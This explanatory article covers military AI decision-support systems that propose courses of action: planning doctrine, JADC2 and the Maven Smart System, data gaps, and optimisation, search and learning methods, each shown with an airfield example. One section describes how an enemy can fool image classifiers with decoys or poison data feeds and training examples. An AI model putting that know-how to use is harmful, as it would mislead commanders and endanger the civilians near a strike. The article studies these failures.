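# Military decision-support systems that propose courses of action: how they work, how they leave the decision to commanders, and how they fail

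## What a commander decides, and where software enters the process

A military commander's staff usually gathers the facts and drafts several possible plans, and the commander picks one and signs an order. Armed forces are now giving parts of that staff work to AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), software that gathers and interprets data and suggests actions, while a human makes the decision. Their use in choosing targets has drawn most public attention. *Beyond Targeting* (2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines their use in resupplying artillery and rocket units with ammunition and in planning each day's military flights.

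In all these uses the commander keeps the power to decide, but it is harder to tell whether the commander is exercising judgement. A commander who has ten seconds, one option and a map that lacks an airfield makes little more than a formal choice. Knowing how a staff plans without software helps to show where judgement lies and where software might displace it.

### How a staff plans

Take an invented case. An earthquake has cracked the only runway at an airbase. The base's eighteen transport aircraft are out flying medicines to a region that the same earthquake has cut off, and none of them can land at home. Repairs will take five days. Three other airfields lie within reach:

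- A military airfield on the coast is the closest and has room for all eighteen aircraft, but little fuel.
- A civil airport has plenty of fuel and parking for ten.
- An inland airstrip has both room and fuel, but it lies an hour's flight farther from the people who need the medicines.

The US Army uses the military decision-making process for such a problem, and staffs that combine several services follow nearly the same steps. A higher headquarters gives the staff a mission, in this case to keep the relief flights going. The staff then analyses the mission by working out what the task requires, what limits apply, what it knows and what it is assuming. For example, until someone inspects the coastal runway, the staff can only assume that it survived the earthquake.

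Around this point the commander gives a short statement of the operation's purpose and the end state wanted, called the commander's intent, which every plan must serve. Here it might read: "Medicines arrive every day, and after five days all eighteen aircraft are undamaged and ready to fly home." The idea predates computers. John Hoehn's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), a Congressional Research Service background report for the US Congress, traces the American practice to the German *Auftragstaktik*, under which commanders gave subordinates a goal and left the method to them. News from the front took hours or days to reach a headquarters, so detailed orders would have been out of date when they arrived. A pilot who knows the intent can still act sensibly when the radio fails and the plan no longer fits the situation.

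Next the staff develops courses of action (COAs), which are possible plans for the mission that the staff offers for comparison. Each COA states who does what, where, when and why. One COA might send all eighteen aircraft to the coast and bring fuel in by road. Another might put ten at the civil airport and eight at the coast. A third might base everything inland and accept fewer flights a day. American planners put every COA through five tests before spending more time on it.

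| Test | What the staff asks | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Would it accomplish the mission and serve the commander's intent? | Park all eighteen aircraft inland and stop flying until the runway reopens. |
| Feasible | Can the force do it with the time, space and equipment it has? | Send all eighteen to the civil airport, which has room for ten. |
| Acceptable | Is the gain worth the cost and the risk? | Land at the coast at night without runway lights to save an hour. |
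| Distinguishable | Does it differ in substance from the other COAs? | Swap two aircraft between airfields and present the result as a new plan. |
| Complete | Does it cover who, what, where, when, why and how? | Name the airfields but no crews, fuel or mechanics. |

Joint doctrine, which covers all the services, uses "adequate" where the Army uses "suitable". A machine could apply some of these tests more fully than others. Feasibility is mostly arithmetic, provided the numbers are right. Acceptability depends on how much risk this commander will bear for this purpose, which no database records. The requirement that COAs be distinguishable applies to the whole set, and it guards against staff presenting the plan they already like alongside two near-copies or two obvious failures.

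The staff then war-games each surviving COA against the enemy's likely actions. One person plays the enemy, and the staff works through each action, the probable reaction and its own response. In the airfield case, most of the threats are natural. If an aftershock closes the coast road, the fuel trucks stop, the coastal tanks run dry on the second day, and the first COA fails unless the staff finds another source of fuel. After war-gaming, the staff compares the COAs against criteria such as flights per day, risk to aircraft and fuel in reserve, and recommends one. The commander may approve it, change it, combine two COAs or tell the staff to keep working. The staff then turns the approved COA into an order.

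A commander decides what the operation is for, which risks are tolerable, and which criteria count most before choosing a plan. Software that leaves the choice of plan to the commander can still affect all of these earlier decisions.

The fair baseline for the software is a tired staff that skips the war-game and offers the commander one finished COA and one half-finished one, rather than a textbook staff with a week to plan. The foreword to a US Army handbook, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, reports that observers of deployed units and of exercises at the Army's training centres had seen units lose the ability to plan in detail over about a decade. Units often had extremely little time to plan, and they responded by leaving out steps. A program that produces three decent COAs in a few minutes might well improve on what such a staff can offer.

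Commanders have always chosen among options that other people wrote, using facts that other people had filtered. But a commander could ask the major who drafted the plan why the fuel had to come by the coast road, and judge the answer partly by knowing the major. Hoehn worries that when an algorithm makes the recommendation, the commander may understand neither the information behind it nor the process that produced it. According to Hoehn, Congress has usually treated authority (who commands) and technology (how they command) as separate subjects, and AI blurs the line between them.

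### From separate networks to CJADC2

The largest effort to put such software into American headquarters is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a concept for linking sensors, data, weapons and commanders across all the services. The domains are land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

The concept was a response to disconnected networks and slow planning. Each service had built its own tactical network, and Army networks could not connect to those of the Navy or the Air Force. Land, air and maritime commanders each wrote their own plans, with large staffs and few computer tools, and often coordinated them by telephone. The Congressional Research Service noted that, under joint doctrine, commanders planned air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead. Pentagon officials argued that a future war might leave only hours, minutes or even seconds for decisions that then took days.

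The expected opponents were China and Russia. Both had studied how the United States fought over the previous twenty years and had built long-range missiles, air defences, jammers and cyber weapons to keep US forces at a distance. The Pentagon responded by planning to confront an opponent from several domains at once. This is harder for the opponent to counter, but it is also harder for American staff to coordinate, which is a large part of the case for automation.

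Pentagon officials often compared JADC2 to Uber, whose software finds the best match between riders and drivers based on distance, travel time and number of passengers. JADC2 would match a target with the best weapon, or a threat with the unit best placed to meet it. The problem of the eighteen aircraft and three airfields looks similar, but an enemy does not cooperate as riders and drivers do, and may jam communications. Hoehn cites sceptics who doubted that any network could connect sensors and weapons reliably under electronic attack. They also asked who would hold authority across domains, and how much human involvement would remain if the network had to make decisions in real time.

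The US Department of Defense has pursued Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) since 2019, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (Mande and Allen, CSIS, 2026). Lloyd Austin, then secretary of defense, approved a strategy in 2021. His deputy, Kathleen Hicks, signed the implementation plan on 15 March 2022 (Seapower, *DoD Announces Release of JADC2 Implementation Plan*, 2022), and the department published an unclassified summary that week. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said the purpose was "dramatically increasing the speed of information sharing and decision making" (C4ISRNET, 2022).

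The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides command into three functions. To "sense" is to collect and combine data from every domain and source. To "make sense" is to analyse the data to understand the situation and predict what the enemy and one's own side will do. To "act" is to make a decision and get it to the people who must carry it out. The strategy places decision-support applications under "act", but it also gives AI a large role in making sense of the data, where machines pass information to one another to speed up the commander's decisions.

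Two passages in the strategy are in tension. One relies on mission command, the modern descendant of *Auftragstaktik*, in which subordinates who understand their superior's intent remain free to act when communications fail or time runs out. The other predicts that AI tools will create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning that a senior commander gives permission in advance and it takes effect when a specified event occurs. Both approaches save time, but mission command still has a person on the spot assess the situation before acting. A pre-approved authority may take effect without anyone judging the particular case, because the only judgement was made weeks earlier about a whole category of cases.

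The Pentagon later added a C, for "Combined", to the front of the name. In military usage "joint" means several services and "combined" means several countries, so CJADC2 includes allies. The new name gave more prominence to an aim already in the 2022 strategy, where information sharing with partners was the fifth of five lines of work. The ideal was a coalition in which every approved member could see and act on data from every other member's command systems.

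The goal in both versions is a "network of networks", as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) describes it, rather than a single machine that anyone could buy. That goal has not yet been achieved. According to CSIS, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide CJADC2 and was not yet tracking progress toward concrete targets. When DefenseScoop asked in August 2026 how far integration across the commands had come, a Pentagon official did not answer directly.

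### Information, recommendations and actions

Definitions of an AI-DSS differ on whether the software stops at recommendations. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes tools that process large volumes of data to generate recommendations for military decision-makers. CSET's definition is broader, covering systems that use AI tools to ingest, generate, share "and act upon" information. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues observe in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that since the arrival of large language models (AI models that have learned from text and can draft plans and orders), developers have begun advertising systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on it.

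It is clearer to sort by output than by product, because one product may deliver all three of the following.

*Information* describes the world. In the airfield case, software analyzes a satellite image and reports that the coastal runway is intact, or shows that the civil airport has ten free parking places. The Maven Smart System, the AI-DSS that US commands use most widely, draws a yellow box around an object that an image-recognition model has detected, and human analysts review the label.

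A *recommendation* proposes an action, such as putting ten aircraft at the civil airport and eight at the coast, with the inland plan ranked second. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, lists creating, modelling, testing and prioritising courses of action among the jobs that AI tools now do or assist with.

An *action by a machine* changes the world without waiting for a person. The software itself sends the diversion message, and the pilots turn.

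*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) similarly treats intelligence processing, recommendations and AI inside weapon systems as separate subjects with separate problems. The separation is useful, but the first two affect each other. If the software wrongly reports that the coastal runway is broken, it rules out every COA that uses the coast before the staff starts work, even though it has recommended nothing.

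Two terms describe the human's role when software can do more than supply information. A system with a *human in the loop* acts only after a human approves, while one with a *human on the loop* acts unless a human stops it. The difference matters when the officer on duty is busy, asleep or unsure. If the software proposes diverting circling aircraft to the coast and the officer doesn't respond, the aircraft keep circling under the first arrangement and divert under the second. An officer who approves forty diversions a minute without reading them is as much in the loop as one who studies each, because the terms don't describe how well the officer understands the case.

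American commanders describe their own practice as the stricter kind. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a March 2026 statement quoted by CSET, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added that AI tools can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds. Both claims can be true, but the first covers only who decides, not how much thought they give the decision.

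Apart from law and custom, that thought matters because software can predict physical events more reliably than human behaviour. In an April 2025 report on campaign-level decisions, CSET distinguished predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. Software should correctly predict how long a transport aircraft needs to reach the inland strip. It is harder to predict whether the civil airport's managers will clear ten parking places during an emergency, or what an enemy will do next. Models of such behaviour are poor and data scarce, and CSET argues that some of the uncertainty will never go away. A program can still display both kinds of prediction with the same apparent precision.

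The process that leads from the cracked runway to the signed order has six stages: data, options, testing, display, decision and order. Sensors and units report on runways, fuel, weather and aircraft. Software or staff officers turn those reports into COAs, then check and rank the COAs. A screen shows the commander some of the results. The commander chooses, and the choice goes out as instructions to crews who have seen none of the earlier stages. An early mistake can persist through all the later stages. If the coastal airfield's fuel figure is a day old, the software can build a plan around fuel that is no longer there, test it against the same figure, rank it first and display it to the commander.

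## How joint command networks feed the software, and what bad data does

Somebody probably typed the day-old fuel figure for the coastal airfield into a spreadsheet. It reaches a commander through a network, a shared store of records and then a map, where it can mislead because it looks exactly like the figures beside it that are only seconds old.

### From a report to the map

Staff in many American headquarters still move data along that route by hand. Analysts read reports from several systems on several screens and retype them into another system, a method the Government Accountability Office (GAO) calls "swivel chair" in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that produced the Maven Smart System (MSS). In an interview quoted by CSIS, he said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent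 of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. These figures are his impression rather than a measurement, but they illustrate the problem MSS was meant to solve.

An AI-DSS takes over most of the work of moving data. It first converts feeds in many formats, such as drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents, into a form that one program can search. In 2024 the MSS at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 separate sources, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites.

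The software must then work out which reports describe the same object. Suppose a drone films a fuel truck on the coast road at 10:02, and at 10:05 a police officer reports a fuel truck three kilometres farther on. A truck doing 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in three minutes, so the software may treat the two reports as one truck. If there were really two, the map now shows only half the fuel on the road. If the software makes the opposite mistake and counts one truck as two, the map shows the commander fuel that doesn't exist.

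Matched reports go into a knowledge base, a store organised around objects rather than the documents that mention them. Palantir, which builds MSS, calls its version the Ontology. Palantir's *The Ontology system* gives the example of an airline that models its flights, aircraft and crew lists this way. The last step is the common operating picture, the shared display of where friendly, enemy and civilian objects are and what the force knows about them.

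CSET describes an AI-DSS by six functions, which extend beyond the map to the steps that follow a decision.

| Function | What the software does | In the airfield case |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps the knowledge base current | Collects satellite images, weather reports and each airfield's fuel figure |
| Generate | Produces information suited to one user's role | Warns the fuel officer that the coastal tanks will run dry on the second day |
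| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | Lets that officer make a screen with only fuel and road conditions on it |
| Automate | Carries out steps that follow a decision | Drafts and sends the diversion messages |
| Share | Gives other authorised users all or part of the knowledge base | Shows the civil airport arrival times but no military data |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing systems | Reads free parking places from the airport's own system |

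The Army's version of MSS exchanges data with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the Army and Marine Corps use to command their artillery. MSS can use that system to identify which units are able to fire and, once a human approves, to send them the target and the order. The Department of War describes an exercise in which an artillery brigade practised deploying a rocket launcher from a transport aircraft while receiving targeting data through MSS. Palantir representatives told the defence publication Janes in May 2026 that a human could approve a target and the software would make the whole connection from sensor to weapon, as Rozouvan reports in *Special Report*.

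Transferring data directly between systems eliminates the typing errors operators make when they copy it by hand, but it also means those operators are no longer there to notice, as they sometimes did, that a number looked odd.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, first tried MSS in August 2020, and CSET notes that the test did not go especially well. The corps kept using it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers and software engineers found and approved targets and eventually fired live rounds at practice targets. Developers changed the software in 90-day cycles. By 2022 MSS was central to the corps's targeting.

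The best-known claim about the system, that 20 people now do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003, is based on those exercises. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews and observation of one development exercise in June 2023. According to Probasco, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, widely considered the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members."

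This is evidence of a real saving in labour. Before MSS, Army fire-support staff had no easy access to satellite data, and they requested, matched and approved each strike by hand. But the comparison is loose, partly because it compares an exercise with a war. The twenty are only the people inside the cell, without the engineers from at least 21 companies who built and adjusted the software, while the other figure includes everybody who supported its cell. Probasco doesn't define "performance" either, so the ratio doesn't show how many targets each cell handled per day or how many it got wrong. Some of the gain must also come from data access and digital forms that involve no AI.

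Officials of the corps told GAO that its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during a contingency operation. They believed that advanced AI tools could raise the number to 5,000, a roughly ninetyfold increase that the corps had not achieved.

Use of MSS has nevertheless grown fast. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a $480 million contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function (Defense News, 2024). MSS had about 20,000 users by 2025, and by early 2026 all the combatant commands had licences. In September 2026 the Pentagon put the number of users at more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands the following month (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). NATO's version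 met the alliance's full technical requirements on 22 June 2026, but when NATO announced this in August, it still had to extend the system across its subordinate headquarters (NATO, 2026).

The number of users doesn't measure how much they rely on the system, or for what. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that the Pentagon's AI chief credits MSS with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. A directive of March 2026 made MSS a permanent programme.

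### A network still in pieces

MSS sits on top of networks that the services are still building separately. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System is meant to connect Air Force and Space Force sensors, systems and weapons, and the Navy has Project Overmatch. The Army is developing Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which has four layers: radios and satellite links that move data, hardware that stores it, a common data layer, and the applications that soldiers use. NGC2 will have its own common operating picture, which was still in development when GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) appeared in August. Two Army divisions have been testing two different software prototypes for it. Army officials told GAO that all units should get the same data capabilities whichever software they pick.

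The combatant commands have added their own systems. GAO's 2025 audit listed separate data-sharing projects at eight of the eleven commands, and officials at several couldn't explain how their work contributed to CJADC2. A senior Air Force official told the auditors that people now largely regard the original idea of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter" as unrealistic. Officials at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office said the department would have no single data repository or integration layer.

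Some gaps between systems come from classification rules and missing agreements rather than software. Staff often classify command data so highly that it can't cross to another network, and once somebody marks a document as not releasable to foreigners, the label is hard to remove. The United States may have agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, but if those two have no agreement with each other, the Americans can't put them on the same network. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found progress in sharing data with partners but said the Air Force's design for connecting American commands to partner networks lacked clear standards for when it would count as fully operational.

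In 2026 the Pentagon responded by seeking more money for the programme that pays for MSS licences and for connecting new data sources. It planned to spend about $240 million in fiscal 2026 and asked for more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) quotes the justification, which was to move from "fragmented deployments" to tools the whole joint force could use. GAO lists all three recommendations from its 2025 audit as open. The Army aimed to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal 2032, but the auditors found no detailed schedule of which units would get it when, and no estimate of its lifetime cost. According to DefenseScoop, the Army replied that the schedule was no longer a limiting factor.

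When networks are fragmented, the common operating picture is shared only by the people and systems that feed it. A blank area on a commander's map may be empty, or it may contain a unit whose data is on another network.

### Records that are missing or out of date

The biggest gap is in data about the force's own side. Over two decades the US military has learned to share surveillance data and the positions of its own units in nearly real time, but CSET found much less progress in sharing routine details such as where the ammunition is, which trucks have drivers, and what each pilot is qualified to do. Squadrons, depots and ground crews keep that information in their own files, often as spreadsheets or slides.

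CSET worked through two cases in which software could use such data, though neither tool exists yet. The simpler one would keep artillery and rocket units supplied with ammunition, which takes four steps. Planners forecast what the units will fire, collect reports of how much ammunition remains, write an order for more, and plan its delivery. MSS already holds the planned targets, so it could help with the forecast. The second step depends on the units' supply reports, which have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The third and fourth need current records of depots, trucks, crews and roads. With all of this data in one place, the software could keep a draft order up to date and produce a delivery plan in minutes.

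The joint air tasking cycle takes 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a day of military flights. Planners fix the target list 36 hours before the flying day begins, then match weapons and aircraft to targets. They finish a master plan about 24 hours before the flying day and issue the order 12 hours before it. The order gives each flight its times, call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling points. A late change to one target can pull aircraft from another mission, which changes the tanker plan and then further missions. One of the CSET report's writers watched the slow cycle frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET compares the scheduling to parcel delivery, for which FedEx and Amazon already use algorithms. It thinks software might do in a few hours, including human review, what now takes 12 to 18. It doubts that software could reliably choose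 the weapons or plan a mission's tactics.

The comparison with FedEx fails on data, because FedEx has current records of its vehicles and workers in one place and the Air Force doesn't. In CSET's example, a target requires four long-range missiles that only specially qualified crews may use. The software finds a squadron with two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two available pilots. But unless somebody has entered the pilots' qualifications, the software has no record of whether they may use the missiles, and the only way to find out is to ask the squadron.

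The outcome depends on how a programmer had chosen to handle blank entries. If the program treats a blank as "qualified", the commander gets a plan that looks complete but fails when the squadron reads it. If it treats a blank as "unqualified", it drops the squadron and the commander never learns that the option existed. It can also mark the plan "qualification unknown" and have someone telephone to check. This shows the gap in the data but is slow, and with hundreds of targets in a cycle, it could require more calls than the staff can make.

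Data owners hold back records because they worry that outsiders will misread them or find mistakes in them. CSET calls these concerns reasonable but wants to address them by involving the owners in the work. There are also signs of improvement. When the Chief Digital and AI Office connected two large data systems during an experiment, planners could immediately see whether a proposed COA would run into supply problems. Previously, they had combined separate documents and slides by hand. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that by September 2026 MSS also supported logistics and readiness work. It is unclear whether those functions cover an individual pilot's qualifications.

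A stale record is harder to spot than a missing one because the field is still filled in. Air planners have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and different commands have often held different versions. In an example from CSET, new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, which names places that forces must not attack. A planner with yesterday's copy still has the building listed as a target. According to press reports citing US officials, outdated intelligence was a cause of the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

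One shared knowledge base would prevent this mistake, since everybody would see the same list, but it can make other errors harder to notice. When two spreadsheets disagree, the staff can tell that one of them is wrong. If the staff loads an old record into a single shared system, all the copies agree, and officers who assume that the software has already cross-checked everything may not look again. A display can reduce the danger by showing when somebody last confirmed each fact by observation. If it shows the time of the last network update instead, the day-old fuel figure appears to be thirty seconds old.

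### Misread images and planted evidence

An image-recognition model can create a false report from a good photograph, whereas the reports discussed so far were true when written. Such models learn from labelled examples and become unreliable when new images differ from those examples. CSET gives the examples of a model trained to find tanks in European or winter scenes that then has to find them in a desert, and a model trained on sharp images that receives blurred ones in combat.

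The confidence score beside a label offers less protection against error than it seems to. A typical classifier divides 100 percent among the labels it has. Imagine one trained on photographs of bombed airfields that labels runways "intact", "cratered" or "blocked". It is given a picture of the coastal runway after the earthquake, with a crack a few centimetres wide running its full length. Because the picture shows no craters or wreckage, nearly all of the 100 percent goes to "intact". The classifier has no label for images unlike its training examples, so the high score means only that "intact" fits better than the other two labels. CSET warns that classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence and that armed forces generally lack tools to detect such failures automatically.

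People sometimes detect these errors. Probasco recounts that during the development of MSS, soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. This is good evidence for having users and engineers work side by side. But those soldiers knew what the right answers looked like, and the developers were on hand. A staff that sees only the finished map, and is far from the place photographed, is much less likely to notice.

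Unlike weather, an enemy can look for conditions in which the model fails and deliberately create them. A wooden launcher with a heater inside may look real to both ordinary and thermal cameras, while the real launcher stands under a roof. An enemy who gets into the network can also corrupt the data feed or the examples the model learns from. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that military AI brings no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. The consequences differ, however, because once NATO depends on these systems, interference with data or models can affect what the alliance can see.

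A system that combines many sensors should in some ways be harder to fool than a lone analyst with a photograph, because a decoy launcher has to look right, give off heat, and perhaps transmit radio signals too. But if a decoy passes those tests, the map shows it as a real launcher supported by several sources, and the error reaches every headquarters that shares the knowledge base.

### Lost connections and repeated reports

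A unit that stops reporting in war may be jammed, destroyed, or keeping its radio off so that the enemy can't find it. Its symbol usually stays at the last reported position on the map until somebody or something changes it. A vehicle that can travel at 30 kilometres an hour and has been silent for twenty minutes could be anywhere within ten kilometres of that position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. A circle that grows with every minute of silence would show this more accurately than a dot, though a map covered in growing circles is harder to use.

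A unit that loses its connection also keeps an old copy of the map, so the unit and its commander may see different things on their "common" picture. To allow for this, NGC2 is meant to work with or without a connection to the cloud, and the Pentagon has requested $60 million for a browser-based command centre for users with weak connections, as DefenseScoop reports. There is little evidence so far of how well these measures work. In early 2026 Army evaluators found NGC2's communications resilient, but the test had not stressed them to full capacity. According to GAO, the evaluators left for later events an examination of how the data layer and the cloud work together when connections are cut or degraded.

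Too many reports can mislead as badly as too few. Suppose a drone photographs what may be a fuel delivery at the coastal airfield. An analyst mentions it in a summary, an allied headquarters translates the summary, and a liaison officer passes it on in a chat. The software ingests the summary, the translation and the chat message, so it now has three reports of a delivery that all came from one photograph.

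Suppose the staff first gives the delivery a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that such a report turns up 80 percent of the time when a delivery has taken place and 20 percent of the time when it hasn't. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 80/20, or four.

| Evidence | Odds of a delivery | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
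| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| Three copies of one report | 4 to 9 | 31% |

A program that can't recognise that the three reports are copies will treat them as independent and show 88 percent where the evidence supports 31. The multiplication is correct, and every sentence in the reports may be too. A commander can't detect the error by looking at the final number.

The remedy is to record where each report came from, so that the software can trace all three back to the photograph and count it once. That is difficult in a coalition, where each country may remove the origin of a report to protect its sources. AI adds another difficulty. A NATO official named Lynch, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), said that when AI has processed shared data, its users must ask whose model produced it and what data that model was trained on. The answer affects whether the software should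 count reports as independent. Three drones from three countries may photograph the coastal runway on three different days, with no country copying another's report. But if all three countries run the same model, with the same gap in its training examples, it can miss the same crack in every country's photographs.

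## How software generates courses of action

Once the staff has a map it trusts, software can produce plans by calculating the best use of resources, by searching through moves and countermoves, by learning from simulated battles, or by having a large language model (LLM) write them. Most of the public evidence comes from research prototypes, because armed forces disclose little about the systems they use. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, warn that this secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature those systems are.

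### Calculating the best assignment

Optimisation works when the staff can write down every choice and what it costs. In the airfield case, each aircraft i needs an airfield j. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if aircraft i goes to field j and 0 if it doesn't. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of sending it there, in this case the minutes it must then fly to reach the people who need the medicines. Let Kⱼ be the number of aircraft that field j can take. The program must

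minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

while obeying two constraints:

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every aircraft i, so that each aircraft has exactly one field.
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Kⱼ for every field j, so that no field exceeds its capacity.

Suppose fifteen of the eighteen aircraft already have places. The remaining three are a jet, a slower turboprop and an old piston-engined aircraft that flies at half the jet's speed. The coast has enough fuel for one more aircraft, the civil airport has one free parking place, and the inland strip has room for all three.

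| Minutes to the relief area | Coast (1 place) | Civil airport (1 place) | Inland strip (3 places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet | 30 | 40 | 90 |
| Turboprop | 36 | 48 | 108 |
| Piston aircraft | 60 | 80 | 180 |

A dispatcher who takes the aircraft in that order and gives each one the nearest free field gets a total of 30 + 48 + 180 = 258 minutes. The optimiser gets 60 + 48 + 90 = 198 minutes by sending the piston aircraft to the coast, the turboprop to the civil airport and the jet inland. It gives the most distant field to the jet because the jet is the fastest aircraft and loses the least time there.

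A person could check every assignment of three aircraft to three airfields by hand. With eighteen aircraft there are 3¹⁸ assignments, about 387 million, before excluding those that exceed an airfield's capacity. Standard methods find the best assignment without trying them all, and they can prove that it is the best.

The proof applies only to the problem as written. The jet and the turboprop burn jet fuel, but the piston aircraft needs aviation gasoline, which only the civil airport stocks. The program's input omits this, so its 198-minute plan sends the piston aircraft to a field where it can land but can't refuel. The missing constraint is xᵢⱼ = 0 wherever field j lacks the fuel that aircraft i burns. With that constraint added, the piston aircraft goes to the civil airport, the turboprop to the coast and the jet inland, for a total of 36 + 80 + 90 = 206 minutes.

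The plan that works takes only eight minutes longer. But a commander looking at the first plan would see correct flying times, correct capacities and the word "optimal". Optimisation also makes this kind of mistake more likely to reach the commander, because a plan that breaks an unwritten rule often scores better for breaking it, and a program that searches for the best score will tend to pick that plan.

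The objective function needs as much care as the constraints. The commander in this case wants medicines delivered every day and all eighteen aircraft undamaged at the end. If cᵢⱼ contains only flying time, the program gives no weight to a short runway or an exhausted ground crew. Adding a penalty for risk requires someone to decide how many minutes of flying time a one percent chance of damage is worth. The commander should make that decision, but in practice a programmer may make it months earlier.

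Researchers have applied the same approach to courses of action in general. *Automated Generation of Diverse Courses of Actions for Multi-Agent Operations* (2025) treats a course of action as a division of tasks among people, vehicles and robots, each better suited to some tasks than others.

### Searching through moves and countermoves

The airfield formula assumes that costs stay the same once the aircraft start to move, but in war they may change, because an enemy who notices aircraft gathering on the coast can attack there. A search program handles this by treating the operation as a game. It takes a possible friendly move, works out the enemy's replies, then the replies to those, and selects the move that leaves its side best placed against a strong opponent. If each side has ten choices per move, six moves, three by each side, give a million possible sequences. A real force has far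 more choices because it moves dozens of units at once.

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for experimental research, tried generating courses of action with software in its Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) program, which *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015) dates to 2004–2008. RAID dealt only with infantry fighting insurgents in a city. It took in a three-dimensional model of the terrain, including doors and windows, along with weapon ranges, the positions and strength of both sides, and the commander's priorities. It used rules of thumb to limit its search to a few promising sequences of moves. After about two minutes, RAID drew the enemy's predicted moves for the next half hour on a map, with recommended friendly moves beside them.

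*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005. The same commander played each mission twice, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people. Five practised players ran the insurgents without knowing whether the commander had RAID or the staff. The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of runs. In the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 points with RAID and 72.3 with the staff.

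These scores suggest that RAID was about as good as the staff, which matters because a commander at that level normally has no staff during a battle. They don't show that RAID was better, because a fair coin would come up heads at least 11 times in 18 about 24 percent of the time. The evidence that RAID was better is stronger for its predictions of where the enemy would go, which on average missed by half as much as the staff's.

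The experiments were much easier for the software than a battle would be. Both sides could see the location, strength and movement of every unit. Ownby and Kott planned to cut the initial information about the enemy to about a quarter in the next phase. The commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the games compared the advice but did not test the commanders' ability to judge it. In one game, RAID labelled an enemy team on the friendly flank "cowardly". The commander kept advancing without reinforcing the flank, and no attack came. But some enemy players had instructions to act out emotions, and a real insurgent might pretend to be frightened to encourage that decision.

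In Deep Green, a project DARPA opened to bidders in 2007, the commander rather than the software would make the first draft, by sketching on a map and talking. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid* quotes the agency's reasoning: "Leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action." A component called Sketch to Plan would turn the sketch into a full course of action. Another, Blitzkrieg, would simulate many ways the battle might then go, and a third, Crystal Ball, would compare those futures with reports from the operation. Crystal Ball would drop futures that became improbable and prompt the commander for options to meet those becoming likely. DARPA meant to add machine-made options later, beginning with "clever mutations" of the human ones.

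With this design, the commander still wrote the plan, which took up the commander's time. The commander would also get a warning before the plan failed, but only if the simulation included the cause of the failure. For example, if Blitzkrieg's model of the relief operation left out aftershocks, the coast road would stay open in every simulated future, and the commander would get no warning that an aftershock could close it.

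### Learning from simulated battles

In reinforcement learning, a program plays a simulated battle repeatedly, receives points for the results, and gradually learns to favor the actions that earn more. The program needs a simulator, a fixed list of actions and a scoring rule, but nobody has to teach it tactics. It also needs a lot of practice; one program played 112,000 simulated battles to learn to command a force in the strategy game StarCraft II.

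A trained program responds quickly, but mainly to situations like those it trained on. Huang, Hu and colleagues argue in *IFPV* (2026) that learned policies often transfer poorly when a force has new vehicles, different weapons or a new starting layout. A program that trained with three airfields may have no action for using a fourth that opens on the second day of an operation.

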